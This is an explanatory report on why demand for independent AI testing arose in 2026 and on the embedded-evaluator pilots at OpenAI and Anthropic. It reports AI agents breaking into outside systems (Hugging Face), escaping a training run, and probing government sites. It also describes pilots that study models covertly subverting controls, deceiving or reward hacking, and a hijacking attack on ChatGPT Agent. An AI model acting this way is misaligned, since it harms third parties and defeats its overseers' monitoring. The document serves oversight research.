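- confirm that every task has a solution;
- tell the model exactly which systems it may attack;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Stricter isolation can make a test less realistic, and live monitoring costs money. Commercial pressure can also push testers to take risks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder hacking test but would have had to buy information about unpublished software flaws. One frontier company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

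Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that testers should examine models during training, since a model can now do harm before its release. Earlier testing would let outsiders spot trouble sooner, but it needs stronger containment because developers understand unfinished models even less well.

### Pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found suspicious records. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on unreleased models for several weeks. The public learned of the training pause on 31 August. By then most of the training had resumed, as had internal and external cyber evaluations, but some high-risk training was still paused.

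OpenAI (2026) says that by 28 July it had shut down the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a wider halt, which covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI said on 26 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it began releasing Astra in early September.

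The pauses did delay research, but each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither halted all its AI development.

In August OpenAI also introduced a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September an agent in a training run got out again and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, yet the run continued for two more hours. By 25 September OpenAI had announced another pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

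## How does concern turn into demand for outside testing?

Worry about AI leads to outside testing when someone has a decision to make about a model, distrusts the developer's account of it, and would decide differently depending on the test result. Most worried people never face such a decision. Some who do would rather ban the model than test it. Companies also buy tests for reasons that have little to do with danger.

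### Why buyers discount a developer's assurances

A developer has seen its model's training data, failed experiments and internal logs, while a hospital or regulator sees the product and a document the developer wrote. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how much such a gap in information can damage a market.

Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so every car sells at the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw and the average falls again. The same thing happens at any price, so no cars are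 sold, even though every sale would have left both sides better off.

Similarly, a careful AI developer cannot charge for the extra months it spent on safety if customers cannot see the difference between its model and a careless rival's.

Yet the AI market has not collapsed, and CNBC (2026) calls the industry "multitrillion-dollar". One reason is that customers can try a model on their own work and soon learn whether it writes good code. They are much less likely to notice a rare flaw, such as a tendency to break into other people's computers when a task is impossible. Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers struggle to judge their quality even after using them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) notes that demand for information about quality is usually stronger for such goods.

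Akerlof lists other remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Dranove and Jin point out that guarantees tend to cover narrow failures. A refund on a subscription would do little to compensate for a catastrophe. A brand name depends on customers' past experience, which may be a poor guide to a new model with new abilities.

In theory, honest sellers could close the gap on their own. The developer with the safest model would publish its results, then the next safest would do the same, until buyers took silence as a bad sign. Economists call this process unravelling. Dranove and Jin report that it often fails in practice, and that this failure creates a need for third parties. In 1894, American fire insurers set up an early example, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. Makers of good devices could use the results to stand out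 from inferior competitors.

In Akerlof's used-car market, the seller knows whether a car is a lemon, but an AI developer may not know what its own model will do. Anthropic learned only in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. A developer may therefore want outside testing to learn about its own model, even if all its customers trust the company.

### When a test is worth paying for

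Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy a new model. Deploying a sound model would earn it $10 million, and deploying a flawed one would lose it $90 million. A test catches 80% of flawed models but wrongly fails 10% of sound ones.

If the chance of a flaw is 10%, 100 such decisions would involve, on average, 90 sound models and 10 flawed ones. Deploying all of them gains 900 and loses 900, for an average of zero. If the company deploys only the models that pass the test, it deploys 81 sound ones and two flawed ones, gaining 810 and losing 180, for an average of 6.3 per decision. Since the company could expect nothing without the test, it should pay at most 6.3 per test.

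The same reasoning works for any chance of a flaw, *p*. Deploying without a test brings an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 10 − 100*p*. Deploying only after a pass brings an average of 9(1 − *p*) − 18*p*, or 9 − 27*p*, because the test blocks a tenth of the sound models and lets through a fifth of the flawed ones. Not deploying brings zero. The test's value is how much it improves on the better of the two alternatives, deploying untested or not deploying.

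| Chance of a flaw | Deploy untested | Deploy only after a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 2% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 30% | −20.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40% | −30.0 | −1.8 | 0 |

If a model has a 1% chance of being flawed before testing, most failed results are false alarms. A model that fails has only about a 7% chance of being flawed, which is below the 10% at which deployment is no longer worthwhile. The company would deploy it anyway, so the test has no value. If the chance before testing is 40%, a model that passes still has a 13% chance of being flawed, so the company would reject it whatever the result. The test has value only if the chance of a flaw before testing is between about 1.4% and 33%.

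Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to order a test or go straight to treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

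Greater worry raises demand for testing only up to a point. When the company's estimate of the risk rises from 2% to 10%, the test becomes more than ten times as valuable, but at 40% the test is worthless because the company no longer wants the model at all. Similarly, a frightened enough public may prefer a ban to testing.

Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* argues that the threshold method leads to too little testing because it assumes that a test's accuracy is fixed. Many tests produce a score, and the user can choose the pass mark. Suppose a stricter mark caught 95% of flawed models but also failed 40% of sound ones. If a model had a 40% chance of being flawed, that test would be worth 1.8 instead of nothing. Very worried people may therefore still want testing if they can make it strict enough.

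The quality of the tester matters just as much. If a compliant tester, hoping for repeat business, catches only 30% of flawed models, the test's value at a 10% chance of a flaw falls from 6.3 to 1.8. The test is now worth something only when the chance of a flaw is between about 3.6% and 12.5%. At 20%, a careful test is worth 3.6 and a compliant one is worth nothing, so a tester known to be lenient loses the more worried customers.

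A customer who does not know about the leniency does even worse. At a 30% chance of a flaw, a company that believes the test catches 80% of flawed models expects to gain 0.9 on average but loses 12.6. *Intermediaries Revisited* challenges the common assumption among legal scholars that certifiers stay accurate to protect their reputations. Critics have repeatedly accused even the most established certifiers of laxity, collusion and self-dealing.

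Real deployers cannot do this calculation precisely, because nobody knows what share of dangerous flaws a frontier test catches. They also may not bear the whole loss, which is one reason demand often comes through politics or the courts.

### From an accident to a policy

The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, experts develop possible solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are thoroughly worked out and easy to implement, which usually means someone prepared them before the public began to care.

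A sudden disaster can bring the streams together. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed the dominant issues in their field. These events could also mobilise interest groups, some trying to draw more attention to the issue and others trying to contain it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Fathom had already proposed licensed testing bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations, in June 2025, more than a year before the attack. The incidents may have made the idea of outside testing easier to adopt.

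*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* warns that the effects of focusing events vary by time and field. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Outrage at the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up spills. Birkland found that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island produced less concrete results. Its effects were less tangible, and the politics were already polarised.

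The Hugging Face attack resembles Three Mile Island in some ways. Stolen code and passwords don't produce striking images, and Republicans and Democrats have begun to differ in how strongly they worry about AI. Federal politicians responded with a voluntary accord instead of a law, but California's governor signed two bills on independent verification in September 2026. Two historical cases are too few to predict which response will last.

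Scandals also helped produce some of America's best-known disclosure laws. Dranove and Jin trace the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act to Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* and other exposés, and the 1962 drug amendments to the babies harmed by thalidomide. They cite Wilson's argument that such laws are normally hard to pass because the benefits are spread thinly over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers who have strong reason to lobby against them. A scandal can overcome this by drawing millions of people's attention at once.

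### Voluntary testing to head off a law

A company may also accept outside testing to avoid something stricter. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this for pollution. The model relies on the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money.

In a simplified version, a strict law would be worth 100 to campaigners and would cost them 60 to win. They would campaign, and end up 40 better off. Now suppose the companies voluntarily make changes worth 50 to them. The law would add only another 50, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the campaigners stop. They end up with 50 instead of 40, and the companies concede half as much, but the public gets a weaker rule than the law would have imposed.

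Maxwell and colleagues also examined releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using growth in conservation group membership as a proxy for a greater threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led companies to release less. This is evidence that public concern can change companies' behaviour before any law passes. The finding applies less directly to testing, because a company can promise access to evaluators without reducing any measurable harm.

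Volunteering can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from companies that have shown they can do more. A developer that admits outside testers for six months might struggle to claim later that such access is impossible.

The clearest example in AI is the voluntary White House accord. OpenAI named it as one reason for signing agreements with four outside assessors in November, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But both leading companies have also supported compulsory measures. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed California's two bills in August and that OpenAI endorsed them the day the governor signed them. OpenAI also said it would prefer a federal requirement.

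A company gives up very little by endorsing a law on the day it is signed. Anthropic's endorsement came earlier and is harder to dismiss. Someone who holds the self-regulation theory could reply that companies want one national rule instead of many state rules, or a law that requires only what they already do. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both opposition to a law and support for it is difficult to test.

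### Liability and insurance

Testing is worth much less to a company that does not pay for the damage. Suppose the deployer facing a 10% chance of a flaw bears only 10 of the 90 in losses, and strangers bear the rest. It would then earn 8 on average by deploying without a test and 7.9 by testing first, so it would refuse even a free test. If a court made it pay the whole 90, the test's value would rise from zero to 6.3, even if no one became more worried about AI.

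Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, therefore want laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm from advanced AI. They also suggest that insurers offer large discounts to developers that pass credible outside assessments. Insurers have their own reason to want these assessments, because the customers most eager to buy cover may be those who know they are risky. Akerlof called this adverse selection and used it to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance at any price. An assessment helps the insurer tell careful customers from careless ones.

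Liability and insurance work less well for catastrophes. An insurer can spread the cost of separate accidents over many customers, but one AI failure could hit all of them at once, as Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge. A developer also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so even under strict liability it would bear only part of the worst losses.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the 2026 incidents is an example of legal pressure, but it did not prompt OpenAI's programme of embedded assessors. The state sued on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the programme, and OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts. Fear of a lawsuit may still have influenced the company, since lawyers could foresee a case long before it was filed.

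### Employees and investors

A company can come under pressure from people it needs, even if its customers and the government are content. *Master Works in Corporate Sustainability* lists investor pressure and "private politics", in which activists target companies directly, among the drivers of companies' environmental programmes, along with regulation and consumer demand. Employees have particular influence in AI because they know more than outsiders and the best researchers are hard to replace.

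Dario Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic after researchers left the company and voiced fears about existential risk. The timing makes it plausible that the departures influenced him, but he may have reached the same view from the incidents or from Anthropic's own research.

Helping testers may also put employees' jobs at risk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If other staff come to believe it too, fewer of them will talk to testers, no matter how much outside access the company formally grants.

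Investors could increase or reduce demand for outside testing. They know less about an AI company than the company itself does, so they might want an independent assessment before putting in money. But they also profit when a company releases models quickly, and a damaging report could lower the value of shares they already hold.

### Steam boilers and the first German inspectors

In the 1860s, almost 500 boilers exploded in Britain, killing more than 700 people. Engineers and mill owners in Manchester had founded an association in 1855 to inspect boilers regularly. Germany had no such body when a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in January 1865, killing one person and injuring several others. According to Tech Policy Press, a qualified technician could have spotted the fault.

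A year later, about 20 boiler owners from the surrounding state of Baden founded a society to inspect and insure their boilers. Other German states and regions followed, and these societies grew into the TÜV organisations, which now test cars, medical devices and much else. Koivula and Tlaie see this history as a model for AI, but want inspectors in place before the first AI disaster.

The Mannheim explosion closely fits the idea of a focusing event, including in that a solution already existed in Manchester. But worry about explosions was never the only motive for joining an inspection association. The Manchester association also promised to save its members fuel. From 1871, membership of a German society exempted boiler owners from state inspection, which gave even unworried owners a reason to join.

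Two differences make a similar outcome less likely in AI. A boiler usually stood on its owner's premises, so an explosion threatened the owner's building and workers. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, the main victim was another company. Boilers also exploded often enough for inspectors to learn which faults mattered, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

### Does rising concern cause the demand?

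Beth Barnes began the work that became METR in 2022, before the large rise in American concern, so the timing fits poorly with a simple account in which public worry led to testing. Her own worries as a specialist probably explain why she started better than the public's do.

Outside testing then spread while overall public concern hardly changed. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In February 2025, the institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, as the first private evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf.

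In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI sold its testing service to developers as a way to improve a model's performance, rather than by appealing to fear. It compared its evaluations to college readiness tests, and the planned subjects included mathematics, reasoning and coding. This is a vendor's pitch, so it shows what Scale AI thought customers would buy, not what they wanted. Still, growth in outside testing can include a lot of work unrelated to catastrophe.

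The surge in demand for outside testing in 2026 followed alarming events. CNBC wrote in October that evaluators had occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier. The reports on the July attack, Amodei's pledge and the White House accord all came in between. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives stayed about level. The incidents may have increased demand mainly by alarming executives, employees and officials, who can order a test, without changing the wider public's view of everyday AI.

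Some of the growth began before the attack. METR announced in August that it had received large donations over the previous six months, so at least some donors had probably committed before July. Public opinion may also have helped indirectly. Half the country was worried, which gave politicians and executives a reason to expect trouble if they ignored an accident, and concern can have this effect even when it isn't rising.

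Greater concern can also lead to pauses in training or more in-house testing, rather than outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, and many Americans would like companies to go further and stop. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were expanding in-house evaluations in November, partly because a single check before launch can miss problems in models that carry out long tasks.

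Companies under closer scrutiny may still refuse some testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the two companies would not give the UK AI Security Institute access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. This happened in September, when both companies also promised to let evaluators work inside them. A company may prefer some testers to others, so a rise in one kind of testing can hide a fall in another.

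Worried people may distrust the testers as well. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long supported work on AI risk. Critics may think such testers exaggerate the danger or, conversely, that they go easy on the companies that give them access. Either belief lowers the value of a test result, as the compliant tester does in the worked example.

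### How to tell the causes apart

Concern, procurement, competition and fear of regulation can all lead a company to sign the same contract. They should leave different traces, however.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | Testing grows after concern rises, even where there has been no recent incident and no law is pending |
| Procurement needs | Customers' contracts ask for tests, mostly of reliability, privacy and legal compliance |
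| Competition | Little-known developers seek certificates first, and lose interest once most rivals have one |
| Avoiding stricter law | Offers of access appear as a bill advances and shrink after it fails |
| Learning about their own models | Developers pay for tests whose results they never advertise |

There is some evidence that procurement creates demand for outside testing. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that measures how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, according to CNBC. A bank choosing a model for its analysts might want those results for reasons unrelated to the risk of human extinction.

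The evidence on competition is mixed. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) studied sellers on eBay UK, which awarded some of them a "top rated seller" badge. The badge raised demand most in crowded markets, where few others had one, and for sellers without a long record. The most prominent promises of outside testing in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already well known in the industry. If AI developers followed the eBay pattern, obscure ones would want testing most. But OpenAI and Anthropic had just damaged their reputations for safety, so they may have needed a certificate more than their fame suggests.

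Fear of stricter law is harder to assess, because companies rarely admit to it. Researchers quoted by Boise State Public Radio said the access OpenAI delivered in November was narrower than what Altman had promised in September. One would expect this from a company doing just enough to reduce political pressure, but also from one that later found that wide access put secrets at risk. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

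The studies of eBay and toxic chemicals could separate causes because they covered many sellers or companies in different circumstances. That is harder with frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, and in 2026 the incidents, pledges, state laws and lawsuit all came within about five months. Developers' motives would be easier to tell apart if legislation stalled and no new incident occurred. A developer that had hired testers to delay legislation would then probably let their contracts lapse, while one that wanted the information would renew them. Researchers could also compare how much access the same developer gives to testers in countries with similar levels of public concern but different laws.

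## What have AI companies agreed to let outsiders test?

Several AI companies have let outsiders test models before release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let some testers work inside their companies as embedded evaluators, who can see much more than earlier testers could. But OpenAI's agreements give these evaluators less access than its chief executive promised, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material from what they publish.

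### Voluntary promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have independent experts do some of the testing before a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish policies for managing severe risks and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. Each company could decide when outside evaluations were appropriate. Neither set of promises guaranteed testers a minimum amount of time or access.

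The promises largely formalized what some companies were already doing. METR tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress since the summits, it cited its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy it had published five months before Seoul. The commitments may still have made it more awkward for a company to stop testing. They also encouraged cooperation. OpenAI counted co-founding the Frontier Model Forum towards its White House promise to work on shared standards.

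Outside testing became routine at OpenAI. The company told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked on testing with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the near-final version. By 2024, Apollo was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft (Apollo Research, 2024).

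One of the government tests shows what an outsider can add. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites that person had logged into.

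Sometimes outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big developers had the resources for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

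The same document includes extracts from testers' contracts. The contracts required OpenAI's written approval for any publication, and they defined confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. A tester bound by such terms would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public about the limits on its work.

These arrangements also focused on models that OpenAI had released or was about to release. Embedding evaluators was attractive mainly because many of the incidents of 2026 happened earlier in development, during training or internal tests.

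### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Employee-level" and "employee-like" access have no fixed meaning, since a security engineer and a salesperson at the same company can open very different files.

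Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on what embedding would require. More than 100 people signed it, some of whom, including the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, run organisations that could do the work. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

- Developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and payment should never depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control.
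- Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak freely to the company's board. Developers may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.
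- Evaluators should have the same relevant access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data. This includes private conversations with staff.

The letter points to the Forum's AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions for evaluations, as one way to make such terms routine. It links to the work of early adopters including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. A common standard would make it easier to compare the access that different companies give, but the letter says evaluators need much more than AEF-1 to be effective.

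OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two terms the principles rely on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as a claim that its safeguards stop a particular kind of attack. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity well enough, and must also state what remains uncertain.

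Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, an Italian news article, reports that OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, test its most important safeguards, measure dangerous capabilities and investigate serious incidents in which a model had misbehaved. Several assessments could run at once, some for months.

The Forum and OpenAI disagreed about how to decide what an evaluator may see. The letter would let evaluators see everything that a senior employee doing similar work can see, with exceptions. OpenAI's principles would provide access in proportion to an agreed question, within legal, security and commercial limits. The evaluator would then have to justify a request, rather than the company having to justify a refusal. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw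 that criminals could exploit, but less obviously necessary for a finding that a company ignored its own rules.

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page voluntary document covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company could probably satisfy it with an ordinary audit and no embedded evaluators. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its pilots, but did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots may well satisfy the accord, but sees the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge.

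In September, Anthropic announced its arrangement with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. METR's separate work at Anthropic is a better guide to what embedding can produce, because it has already led to a public report. METR's researchers could hardly have studied the causes of Anthropic's faster progress from outside, but readers have to take much of their conclusion on trust because of the company's redactions.

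### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The pilots differ a good deal.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
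| Duration | Four months, with six people | n/a | n/a | Six weeks |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | A few models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | Two public reports | Findings as the work goes on | Findings, after redaction | One public report, covering released models only |
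| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | n/a | n/a | n/a | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

Apollo's pilot tests four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the others, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if OpenAI would have missed them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the project builds on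 earlier joint work with OpenAI, including research on how models behave when they know they are being watched.

Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), instead of testing models from scratch. Suppose the tests find deception in 1% of a model's runs. The true rate is about 1% if they catch nearly every case, but about 10% if they catch only one in ten. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

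METR will choose its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI, and will look for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. According to IT Pro, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Transluce planned to start in early December, so its pilot should run into January 2027. Apollo's four months would last until at least mid-March. Outsiders can judge only the terms of the agreements until the reports appear.

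### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

The pilots fall furthest short on access. Transluce says its access will not be comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

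In a proposal published in October, METR said outside researchers conducting such an assessment should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's pilot would be "less expansive" than that proposal, according to Mother Jones.

The terms are better on transparency. Transluce controls the wording of its report, subject to redactions, and will give the unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take complaints directly to that committee. Transluce's announcement sets out the main terms, whereas OpenAI's contract extracts from 2025 show that the terms themselves were confidential.

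But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is serious because a research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed dangerous behaviour in a similar model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not. The Forum's letter would allow OpenAI to delay publication of such a finding for security reasons, but not to withhold it indefinitely.

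The assessors' independence varies. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which is stricter than the Forum requires. But OpenAI must approve each person who joins the pilot, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, but it could also use the screening to keep out a critic. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests that it wants to stay independent.

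OpenAI chose several organisations, as the Forum asked, but their work is mostly about whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. The first pilots do not measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, though other outside testers do that before releases. The pilots also seem to overlap little, which lets them cover more topics but makes it less likely that two assessors will examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

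Transluce's published terms don't mention protection against retaliation. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes to return has some reason to avoid offending the company, even without any threats.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics object mainly that OpenAI has too much influence over what the assessors examine. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditors will achieve their purpose only if a company gives them real employee-level access instead of hiring them for a specific job. Von Arx makes the related point that employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked.

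This is a strong objection, because some of the 2026 incidents, such as the German wiki case and Anthropic's January break-in, were discovered where nobody had planned to look. An assessor with a narrow task could do it perfectly and still miss such a case. An assessor who read staff messages or talked freely to engineers would have more chances to hear about one.

Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine cites the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which the outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' work as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. This is good evidence that short visits produce weaker work, but it is less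 relevant to the new pilots, two of which last between six weeks and four months. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors to do valuable work. But he says the pilots do not fulfil Altman's pledge, and he hopes OpenAI will treat them as a step towards broader access.

OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with them, said the company was providing "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Depending on what an evaluation needs, assessors can use resources including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to an OpenAI list quoted by IT Pro. Few outside testers have had comparable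 access. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

The claim about standards is only partly convincing. AEF-1 and the Forum's five conditions already existed, though neither had been used in many embedded assessments. OpenAI's argument about security is better. A company's internal messages contain a lot that is unrelated to safety, and a leak could expose secrets or employees' private affairs. That could justify limiting assessors to certain Slack channels, but it does not easily explain why they can't read any.

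The assessors defend the arrangement mainly by saying that they can tell the public about its limits. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

For example, suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Under the rules on employee statements, Apollo cannot publish this claim on the engineer's word alone. It must either confirm the claim independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not learn that the system had been off.

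A right to disclose refusals makes it more embarrassing for OpenAI to withhold evidence. But assessors can report a refusal only if they knew what to ask for, so the objection about narrow access still applies. A refusal also does the company little harm unless a customer, regulator or board member acts on it. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and a company could apply one of these reasons to almost any sensitive document. Outsiders would learn of the refusal but have difficulty judging whether it was justified.

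### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Other companies have made less specific promises. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord. The AI Evaluator Forum also cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluation. Musk's public response to Amodei's essay, reported by the news agency ANI as "Dario is right", does not commit xAI to any particular evaluator, date or level of access.

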